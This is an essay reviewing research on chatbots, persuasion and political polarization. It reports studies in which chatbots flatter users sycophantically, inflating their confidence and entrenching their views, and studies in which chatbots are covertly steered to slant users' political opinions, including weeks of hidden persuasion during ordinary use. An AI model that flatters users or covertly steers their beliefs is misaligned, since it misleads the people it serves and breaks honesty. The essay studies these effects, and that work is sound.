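Hackenburg's team tailored arguments in three ways. They gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that came with such details, or used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. In the later version of their paper, untailored arguments had an effect of 8.5 points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

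| Change to the chatbot | Points added to its persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a reward model to choose persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Replacing GPT-4o with a later version of similar size | 3.5 |

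Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other results are more favourable to tailoring. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites political experiments in which tailoring was the most effective strategy, but that finding came from an unplanned analysis. The type of information used for tailoring may matter, since it's hard to predict from a person's age and party which argument will appeal to them.

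Tailoring an argument to someone is different from accommodating their views. A chatbot assigned to argue for a higher minimum wage might tell Ben, a shop owner who opposes it, that better-paid staff quit less often. The argument fits Ben's situation but is still meant to change his mind. An accommodating chatbot would instead tell him that a higher wage could hurt his shop. Hackenburg's 0.43-point estimate covers only tailored arguments, so it doesn't show that accommodation has little effect on beliefs.

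### Slants that users don't know about

A chatbot can also influence people who only want information. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues as early evidence that conversations with chatbots may sway voters.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested politically slanted chatbots on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. They added hidden text to each message to make GPT-3.5 liberal or conservative, and left a third version neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version.

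Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasion techniques but framed the choices differently. For example, the conservative one talked about "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society.

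When Democrats used the liberal chatbot and Republicans used the conservative one, their changes to all four parts of the budget also differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral chatbot. In a second task, on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a chatbot on the participant's own side had a significant effect only on the topic that the other party tends to support. People may already have agreed with their own side's position too strongly to move much further.

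Fisher's team measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for longer. In a side experiment, they paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

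These slants were all deliberate. Aldahoul and colleagues compared steered models with the same models without steering. The steered models moved voters 3.5 points toward the model's position, but the unsteered ones had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out even quite small effects. So a model's default lean may have little effect on a user's views in one conversation, even though it shows up clearly on questionnaires.

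### Does it help to notice the slant?

In Fisher's experiment, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. People who said they knew more than average about AI shifted somewhat less on a few measures. Neither result is strong evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice a bias or to know about AI.

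The effect of a warning is easier to test than the effect of noticing bias, because researchers can decide who gets a warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut belief change by 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI in general. A warning may work better than noticing bias because people get it before they have absorbed the argument.

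The same suspicion can also lead people to keep false beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's mistaken beliefs. Short messages suggesting that it favoured the other party reduced the correction by 28%. A general warning about AI persuasion could also weaken corrections if it makes people doubt accurate answers as much as slanted ones.

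### Do some people dig in?

A chatbot that challenges people's views could push them the opposite way if they resist it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to some of its 336 participants. They discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that argued for less spending, argued for more, or stayed neutral. The researchers instructed the two slanted versions to appeal to fiscal responsibility without naming fiscal conservatism.

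On average, people moved in the expected directions, though the chatbot arguing for cuts didn't do significantly better than the neutral one. Wise's team conclude that a third of conservatives resisted the argument for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the argument for an increase. Those figures look less dramatic when compared with the results for the neutral chatbot.

| Participants | Chatbot | Favoured more spending | Favoured less | No change |
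|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Argued for less | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Liberals | Argued for more | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |

The difference among conservatives is three people, 12 out of 35 instead of nine. Eight of those 12 had chosen a lower level of defence spending but wanted more money for things like infrastructure, which isn't obviously resistance. Most of the liberals who "resisted" didn't change their minds, and liberals moved toward less spending no more often than with the neutral chatbot. A few people may have become more entrenched, but the study is weak evidence that a challenging chatbot has this effect.

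### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots that agree with people could entrench their views more easily than chatbots that challenge them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. People also preferred these chatbots and tended not to see their agreeableness as a bias. The researchers warn of AI "echo chambers", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

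In these experiments, chatbots that the researchers had made explicitly agreeable only sometimes changed attitudes. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, including support for public policies, redistribution and investing. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more agreeable. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it weakened people's initial leanings, and those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar participants who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result,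 82% expected the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from new information. Someone who has only thought of reasons for a choice can learn from a chatbot that gives five reasons for it and three against. Making the chatbot more agreeable weakened this moderating effect, but people still didn't end up significantly further apart than those who had decided alone.

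Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one, and people rated the second as less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues studied whether people prefer validation to being challenged, which is a different comparison, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Both make sense if people like some agreement but not too much.

Chatbots may change people's confidence more easily than their positions. People who used Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot became more confident in their decisions even as those decisions became more moderate. Some of that confidence was justified, because they also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths found a less healthy rise in confidence among people trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers.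 With a standard GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable model can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe.

In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal dispute (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). But Conlon and Schwardmann note that an earlier version of this work compared agreeable chatbots with ones made to be less agreeable, so it doesn't show how people would have felt without a chatbot.

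### What changes over months of ordinary use?

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to discuss a chosen topic and measured their views soon afterwards. To test how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

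Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have moved support by about 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers paid for at least ten conversations a week and added suggestions to discuss the economy. Politics is also a small part of ordinary use. Velez's team cite Anthropic data from September 2026 in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

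The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. Even among people who received them, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to argue received more arguments but didn't change their views more than others did. So paid sessions probably overstate the influence of a chatbot that slips political remarks into other conversations.

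They may be a better guide for people who bring up politics themselves. Adam Johnson, who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT, gave it far more opportunity to influence a vote than most of Velez's participants did. But people who talk politics with a chatbot may also follow politics closely and be harder to persuade.

A single session could also understate the effect of a familiar chatbot. Trust in Velez's chatbot rose slightly during the first four weeks, and Akbulut and colleagues found that how competent, useful and close a chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But Velez's participants who trusted the chatbot weren't significantly easier to persuade. The experiment also covered only one issue, while a general political lean could affect answers on hundreds.

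The effect on beliefs also depends on how slanted the chatbot is. These experiments mostly used chatbots instructed to take a side, whereas memory moved ChatGPT's answers only slightly in the Princeton audit, so memory's average effect on beliefs is likely to be small.

Velez's chatbot argued against its users, so the experiment can't show what months of agreement would do. Participants whose chatbot argued with them were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that agrees with the user may not put people off this way. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed users of agreeable chatbots for three weeks and found changes in how they approached their closest relationships, but the study didn't cover their politics.

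## Would tailored answers raise or lower polarization?

Tailored chatbot answers could leave people further apart politically than they would be if everyone got the same answers, but closer together than if they had no chatbot. The toy model below uses numbers made up for illustration to show how both can be true.

### Two users and one chatbot

Put Ana at −1 and Ben at +1 on a left-right scale, and the chatbot's default answer at −0.4. If *u* is the user's position, *m* the default answer and *t* the amount of tailoring, then

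answer = (1 − *t*)*m* + *tu*

At *t* = 0 both users get the default answer, and at *t* = 1 each gets their own view back. Above 1, the chatbot outdoes the user. Reading the answer moves the user's belief a fraction *k* of the way toward it:

new belief = *u* + *k*(1 − *t*)(*m* − *u*)

The table uses *k* = 0.1, so each user moves a tenth of the way.

| Tailoring (*t*) | Answers to Ana and Ben | Their beliefs afterwards | Gap in beliefs | Average belief |
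|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 and −0.40 | −0.94 and +0.86 | 1.80 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.55 and −0.05 | −0.955 and +0.895 | 1.85 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −1.00 and +1.00 | −1.00 and +1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.30 and +1.70 | −1.03 and +1.07 | 2.10 | +0.02 |

Without tailoring, Ben moves further than Ana because he starts further from the default answer. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.80, and their average shifts slightly to the left. With a little tailoring, they get different answers, but each answer is still more moderate than its reader's view, so their views converge. Full tailoring leaves their views unchanged, and the gap grows only in the last row, where the answers are more extreme than the users' own views.

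The same quantity, *k*(1 − *t*), sets both how much of the gap closes and how far the average moves toward the default answer. Tailoring therefore reduces both the convergence and the shift toward the chatbot's lean, and a developer who halves one also halves the other.

Tailoring only one person's answer partly solves this problem. If the chatbot gave Ana the default answer and tailored Ben's with *t* at about 0.57, their answers would be −0.4 and +0.4. Each of them would move 0.06 toward the centre, leaving the average at 0 and the gap at 1.88. A default answer of 0 for both would also leave the average at 0, but would narrow the gap further, to 1.80. Changing the default answer therefore corrects a lean with less loss of convergence than tailoring does.

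A wrong guess about the user can also push people apart. Suppose Carl, a moderate Republican, is at +0.5, and the chatbot tailors its answer to a typical Republican at +1. With *t* at 0.7, the answer is +0.58, to the right of Carl's own view. Tailoring to a stereotype can therefore make a moderate more extreme, even when the same level of tailoring to the person's real position would not.

### A test with real people

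The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann comes close to testing this pattern, because the suggested opening message to the chatbot included which way the participant was leaning. Among people who decided without a chatbot, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. The standard chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth. With the more agreeable version, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed.

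The toy model predicts this as *t* rises toward 1. In the experiment, even the more agreeable chatbot showed no sign of having passed that point. To see whether other chatbots might have, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 more models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more agreeable version, and one-sidedness did not trend upward after 2024.

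Most of the decisions were economic, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. One asked about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Participants had no party position to defend on that policy, and convergence may be harder on issues where they do, such as abortion or immigration.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model tracks what people believe but not how sure they are. When *t* = 1, Ben's position stays the same, but he may become more certain of it if the chatbot picks examples that fit his belief. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, this could happen even to someone who reasons without bias, if they assume the examples are a fair sample. He might then shift less in response to a good argument from the other side.

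It also assumes the chatbot persuades everyone equally. If Ana trusts it and Ben ignores it, only Ana moves. The gap then shrinks only to 1.94, and the average shifts to the right, because the default answer is to the right of Ana. If a little tailoring persuaded Ben to take the chatbot seriously, the gap would shrink to 1.85. This is probably the best argument that tailoring could reduce polarization, but it depends on conservatives ignoring answers that aren't tailored to them.

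Information about a user can also help a chatbot argue for a position that the user doesn't hold, which increases *k* rather than *t*. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation of group opinion, found that personalization had little effect when the chatbot was neutral and a larger effect when it agreed or disagreed with the user. But in Hackenburg's experiments on real people, tailoring an argument made it only about 5% more persuasive, which would raise *k* from 0.1 to 0.105.

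Finally, the toy model leaves out whether Ana and Ben like each other, and every change in it is permanent. These simplifications matter because the experiments that follow changed people's feelings more than their positions, and most of the changes faded.

### The case that chatbots moderate

Some writers expect chatbots to bring people together. John Burn-Murdoch argued this in a March 2026 Financial Times article, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He says the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices by letting many more people publish, while elites and experts dominated radio and television because they were expensive to enter. He thinks chatbots are more like radio and television.

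The philosopher Dan Williams calls chatbots a "technocratising" force, meaning that they shift influence back toward experts. His argument is mainly about incentives, according to *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026). AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level help, and a chatbot that gives partisan or false answers is a worse product that could also damage the company's reputation or get it sued. Social media companies, by contrast, can profit from whatever holds people's attention.

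Matthews concludes in *Pro-social media* that chatbots will tend to give people a shared picture of events. For example, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X argued over whether she had been trying to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and it answered that she had not. Many of Musk's followers disliked that answer, but Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar ones.

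This argument depends on chatbots giving everyone much the same answer, which Matthews says they do "until you prompt them or give them context". Memory supplies context automatically, so the argument weakens as memory affects answers more. Matthews's biggest doubt is sycophancy, though he suspects it causes serious trouble only for a minority of users who have given the chatbot a lot of context.

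Convergence has drawbacks too. In the mid-1960s, 90% of American televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts. Viewers shared a narrow picture of the world. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A chatbot that brings everyone closer to its default answer would likewise spread any error or lean in that answer.

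*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. The paper favours personalization partly as a remedy for this sameness. But it warns that if everyone relies on a differently tailored chatbot, people may lose the common facts they need to disagree productively.

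### Burn-Murdoch's test and its critics

Burn-Murdoch supported the argument with a simulation, which James Rosen-Birch describes and criticises in UnHerd (2026). Language models played the users, and half of them were told what to believe, based on survey data. The simulated users discussed politics with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position as 80% of the old position plus 20% of the chatbot's. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and toward moderate views that fit expert opinion. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right.

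In the toy model, this is *k* = 0.2, so without tailoring the gap between Ana and Ben must fall from 2 to 1.6, whatever real people would do. The simulation can therefore show that chatbots' answers are more moderate than many users' views, but the effect of those answers on beliefs is an assumption.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch supported it with Hackenburg's experiments, which instructed chatbots to persuade people. The figure is plausible for chatbots of that kind, because people who began on the opposing side moved about 15 points on a 100-point scale and had between 50 and 100 points to go, so they covered roughly 15% to 30% of the distance. But a chatbot answering an ordinary question usually isn't trying to persuade, and Aldahoul's team found no detectable effect from chatbots like that. A realistic *k* for one ordinary conversation could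 be close to zero.

Another objection is that a language model playing a user isn't good evidence of how a person would react. Rosen-Birch also says that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. The chatbots could learn a simulated user's opinions from the discussion, but UnHerd's account of the method includes no memory or stored profile. The test therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that has months of information about its user.

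Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, are more worried about what chatbots will become. They accept that chatbots have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but point out that researchers designed those chatbots to challenge users with evidence. A company that earns money from advertising has a reason to do the opposite, because people may spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks annualized revenue from the ads had passed $100 million.

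OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger lies in many small design decisions meant to keep people using the product. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are mildly reassuring. They found no recent rise in sycophancy, and their participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly lower. But they accessed the models through developer interfaces, and advertising in chatbots is too new for its effects to be clear.

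### When ordinary chatbots discuss policy with real people

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) provide a better test of the moderation argument. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policies on climate, taxes, benefits, voting and AI with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone. A control group talked to a chatbot about travel.

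The researchers compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Researchers measure the participants' opinions before and after.

On average, the chatbots moved opinion in much the same direction as the deliberative polls had, but they didn't narrow the average gap between Democrats and Republicans. The deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be due to chance. Individual opinions also spread out slightly, although the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant.

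People did change their minds, with answers to the questions about American politics moving by almost a point on average, but they didn't move toward each other. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely to agree with someone than a political opponent in a discussion group is, but they didn't test this. If so, *t* in the toy model would be close to 1, even though the chatbots learned users' views only from the conversation.

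This result is evidence against the claim that chatbots will depolarize people by default, but it doesn't show that they polarize people. Each participant had only one conversation of about ten minutes.

### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Chatbots can reduce hostility when researchers design them to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, described their position, and then had a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

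The researchers compared everyone else with the people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that unexpectedly agreed with them reduced people's affective polarization by 5.3 points; the average before the experiment was 47.5. It also made them think the other party's views were closer to their own. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder toward their own party, and they didn't like the other party much more.

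Participants' own positions on the issue hardly changed. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) had 500 Democrats and Republicans discuss environmental policy for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Afterward, they felt 4.3 points warmer toward their opponents on a 100-point scale. They also estimated their opponents' beliefs more accurately, and the people whose estimates improved most tended to warm most.

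The chatbots exaggerated both parties' positions. The simulated Republican expressed less concern about buying environmentally friendly products than real Republicans do. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more extreme, so even a somewhat stereotyped chatbot made their view of Republicans more accurate.

In another of the team's experiments, participants spent five minutes discussing immigration with a simulated opponent or debating cats and dogs with an ordinary chatbot. They then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes. Among those who had talked to the simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The difference is small, but it is a difference in behavior, not just in survey answers.

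In a follow-up with 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth fell within a week from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Pooling this result with an earlier experiment gave a small lasting effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

The style of the conversation seems to matter less than who argues for which side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, in either a competitive debate or a cooperative discussion, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

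Affective polarization fell more among people who defended their own view while the chatbot presented the other side than among people who had to argue against their own view. Debate and discussion worked about equally well for the first group, but discussion worked better for the second. Across all conditions combined, talking to a chatbot had no clear advantage over writing an essay, though the essay group was small.

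None of the chatbots that reduced hostility both shared the user's party and agreed with the user. But a tailored answer could still reduce hostility. If Ben asks why Democrats want a higher minimum wage, a chatbot could describe their reasons fairly and then say that his objections have merit. That answer would lean toward Ben on the policy but might still make him dislike Democrats less. An answer that agreed with him and caricatured Democrats would probably make him dislike them more, even though both answers might get the same left-right score.

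### Reddit after the launch of ChatGPT

Ideological polarization may already have risen online while affective polarization fell. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It scored each comment's politics by comparing its phrases with those that members of Congress used in 2021.

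After the release, liberal commenters wrote more liberal comments and conservative commenters wrote more conservative ones. The change was large enough to move a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile. The average drop in toxicity would move a median comment to about the 20th percentile.

Wang and colleagues couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they estimated its use from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. The ideological shift was strongest among people who commented less often, whose writing also showed more signs of AI help. Comments that showed these signs tended to echo the post they were answering. This made replies to the other side more moderate but reinforced agreement within each side, and the second effect was larger.

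If this explanation is right, sycophancy can divide a forum without any memory feature, because the chatbot only has to agree with the text it is given. The comments were also more polite, which may explain why the forum became both more divided and less hostile.

The fall in hostility may have other explanations. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, and although the researchers ran several checks to rule out the elections and wider trends on Reddit, a before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause. Hostility also fell in comments that people seem to have written themselves. Wang and colleagues think this reflects a change in the forum's norms, but something other than ChatGPT could have made the forum calmer.

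Chatbots could also distort the measure of ideology. A chatbot that polishes someone's rough remark may add phrases that politicians use, which would make the comment score as more partisan even if its author's opinion hadn't changed. The study is therefore better evidence about how people write in public than about what they believe.

### What experiments on social media feeds found

The worry about tailored chatbots resembles an older one, that social media feeds trap people in echo chambers where they meet only views like their own. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of that worry, a Facebook experiment during the 2020 American election. The experiment cut how much content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were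 or how much they disliked the other party.

Showing people more of the other side hasn't reliably helped either. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment in which replacing people's feeds with ones that leaned the opposite way increased engagement but not people's reported understanding of their opponents. In another experiment, recommending accounts from the other side made users less willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them.

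The tone of a feed may matter more than its political balance. Asia Times quotes a 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed. Chatbots seldom write in that tone, so a tailored chatbot may increase dislike of the other side less than a feed, even if it agrees with its users just as often.

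The Facebook result is some reason to doubt that modest tailoring would change many people's views, but chatbots work differently from feeds. A feed selects posts that other people wrote, and users can usually see who wrote them and scroll on to something else. A chatbot writes one answer to the user's own question, often with no visible author or rival view beside it, and it can answer the user's objections. Users can discount a post they know comes from a partisan account, but Ben may not know that his answer about the minimum wage differs from Ana's.

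Experiments on feeds also changed what some people saw while the rest of society stayed the same. If most people got their political information from tailored chatbots, Ana and Ben could arrive at a town meeting with different facts about the same wage law. An experiment that measures each person's opinions separately could miss the problems this causes.

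## Could people of different politics end up with different chatbots?

Ana and Ben might also get different answers about the minimum wage because they use different chatbots. People already choose newspapers and television channels partly by their politics, a habit known as political sorting, and they could choose chatbots the same way. Companies can use feedback from users to train new versions of their chatbots. If one chatbot's feedback comes mostly from progressives and another's mostly from conservatives, their answers could become more politically different even if neither company intends it.

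Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It requires three things:

- Users' politics must affect which chatbot they choose.
- Feedback from those users must change the chatbot's answers, including on questions they never rated.
- The resulting differences must be noticeable enough to affect later choices.

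Some experimental evidence suggests that people's politics affect which chatbot they choose, and that user feedback changes a chatbot's answers. Nobody has directly tested whether users respond to the differences that feedback creates.

### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots?

*Political identity drives choice of large language models* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on choice. As Törnberg and colleagues summarise the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems, labelled with either brand names or neutral names, and later chose a system to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one, so paying for correct answers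 didn't remove the partisan difference.

In 71% of cases, participants returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with 25% expected by chance. Based on the reported figures, the rate was about 65% with neutral names and 77% with brand names. Participants may sometimes have returned simply because they thought the system gave better answers.

People sort themselves by politics more when the chatbots' political leanings are more obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. The menu listed examples of each one's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-wing chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing one. The left-wing chatbot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives.

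Other evidence suggests that people may not choose chatbots by their politics. People tend to avoid human sources from a rival group, but *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* argues that AI can get around this. That advantage may depend on people seeing AI as belonging to neither side, in which case a chatbot with a political reputation could lose it. According to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed not to want a chatbot that keeps them in an echo chamber. But Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views, even though these left them less informed. People may want balance but still choose a chatbot because its views sound reasonable to them.

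### Most users still share a chatbot

Outside experiments, there isn't much room yet for people to sort into different chatbots by politics. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini, 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*. Since 49% used any chatbot, about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT. Even if every Grok user were a Republican and every Claude user a Democrat, most chatbot users in both parties would still use ChatGPT.

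Gottfried and colleagues also report that Republicans and Democrats are almost equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%). But *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If heavier users give more feedback, Democrats may have somewhat more influence on the products that both parties use.

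Figures by party for individual chatbots are scarce. EMI's *Who Knows Generative AI* measured familiarity rather than use, and found that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT. He et al. cite preliminary work suggesting that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity when they ask a chatbot to check a post.

### Chatbots sold on their politics

Grok seems to have gained its reputation before its answers differed much from those of other chatbots. Musk promoted it as "anti-woke", but in 2025 American readers rated its answers among the most left-leaning. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok's positions on ten polarizing statements were close to those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A reputation could therefore start the loop by attracting conservatives before the answers differ much.

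In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections and told them not to hedge. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). Each model refused more than a fifth of the requests. When the group turned off web search and listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused every request in 441 of the 479 elections. The group tested the models through developer interfaces. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users probably wouldn't see such a stark contrast.

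There is no evidence that conservative users caused the shift that Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Musk's stated wish for a chatbot closer to his own views is a simpler explanation. Companies can deliberately make their chatbots differ politically, without any feedback loop.

Some smaller chatbots are more openly partisan, such as Arya, from the social network Gab. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) compares Arya with five mainstream chatbots. Brookings found that new chatbots on conservative social media sites were dividing the market but performed unevenly. Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets may not accept a worse chatbot just because they prefer its politics.

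Andrew Hall sees an argument for offering models with different political views. He told Stanford GSB that no single company would then dictate values to everyone, but that people might choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe. Rozado gives the same warning in a paper for the Manhattan Institute.

### Can feedback pull two copies of a model apart?

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three open models. Each model wrote eight answers to each of the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most in OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions. Simulated users then indicated which answers they preferred. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other the shares were reversed. After training each copy on its users' preferences, the researchers gave both copies 160 new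 questions on which the parties disagree.

The Qwen2.5-1.5B copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the new questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, and in every run the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

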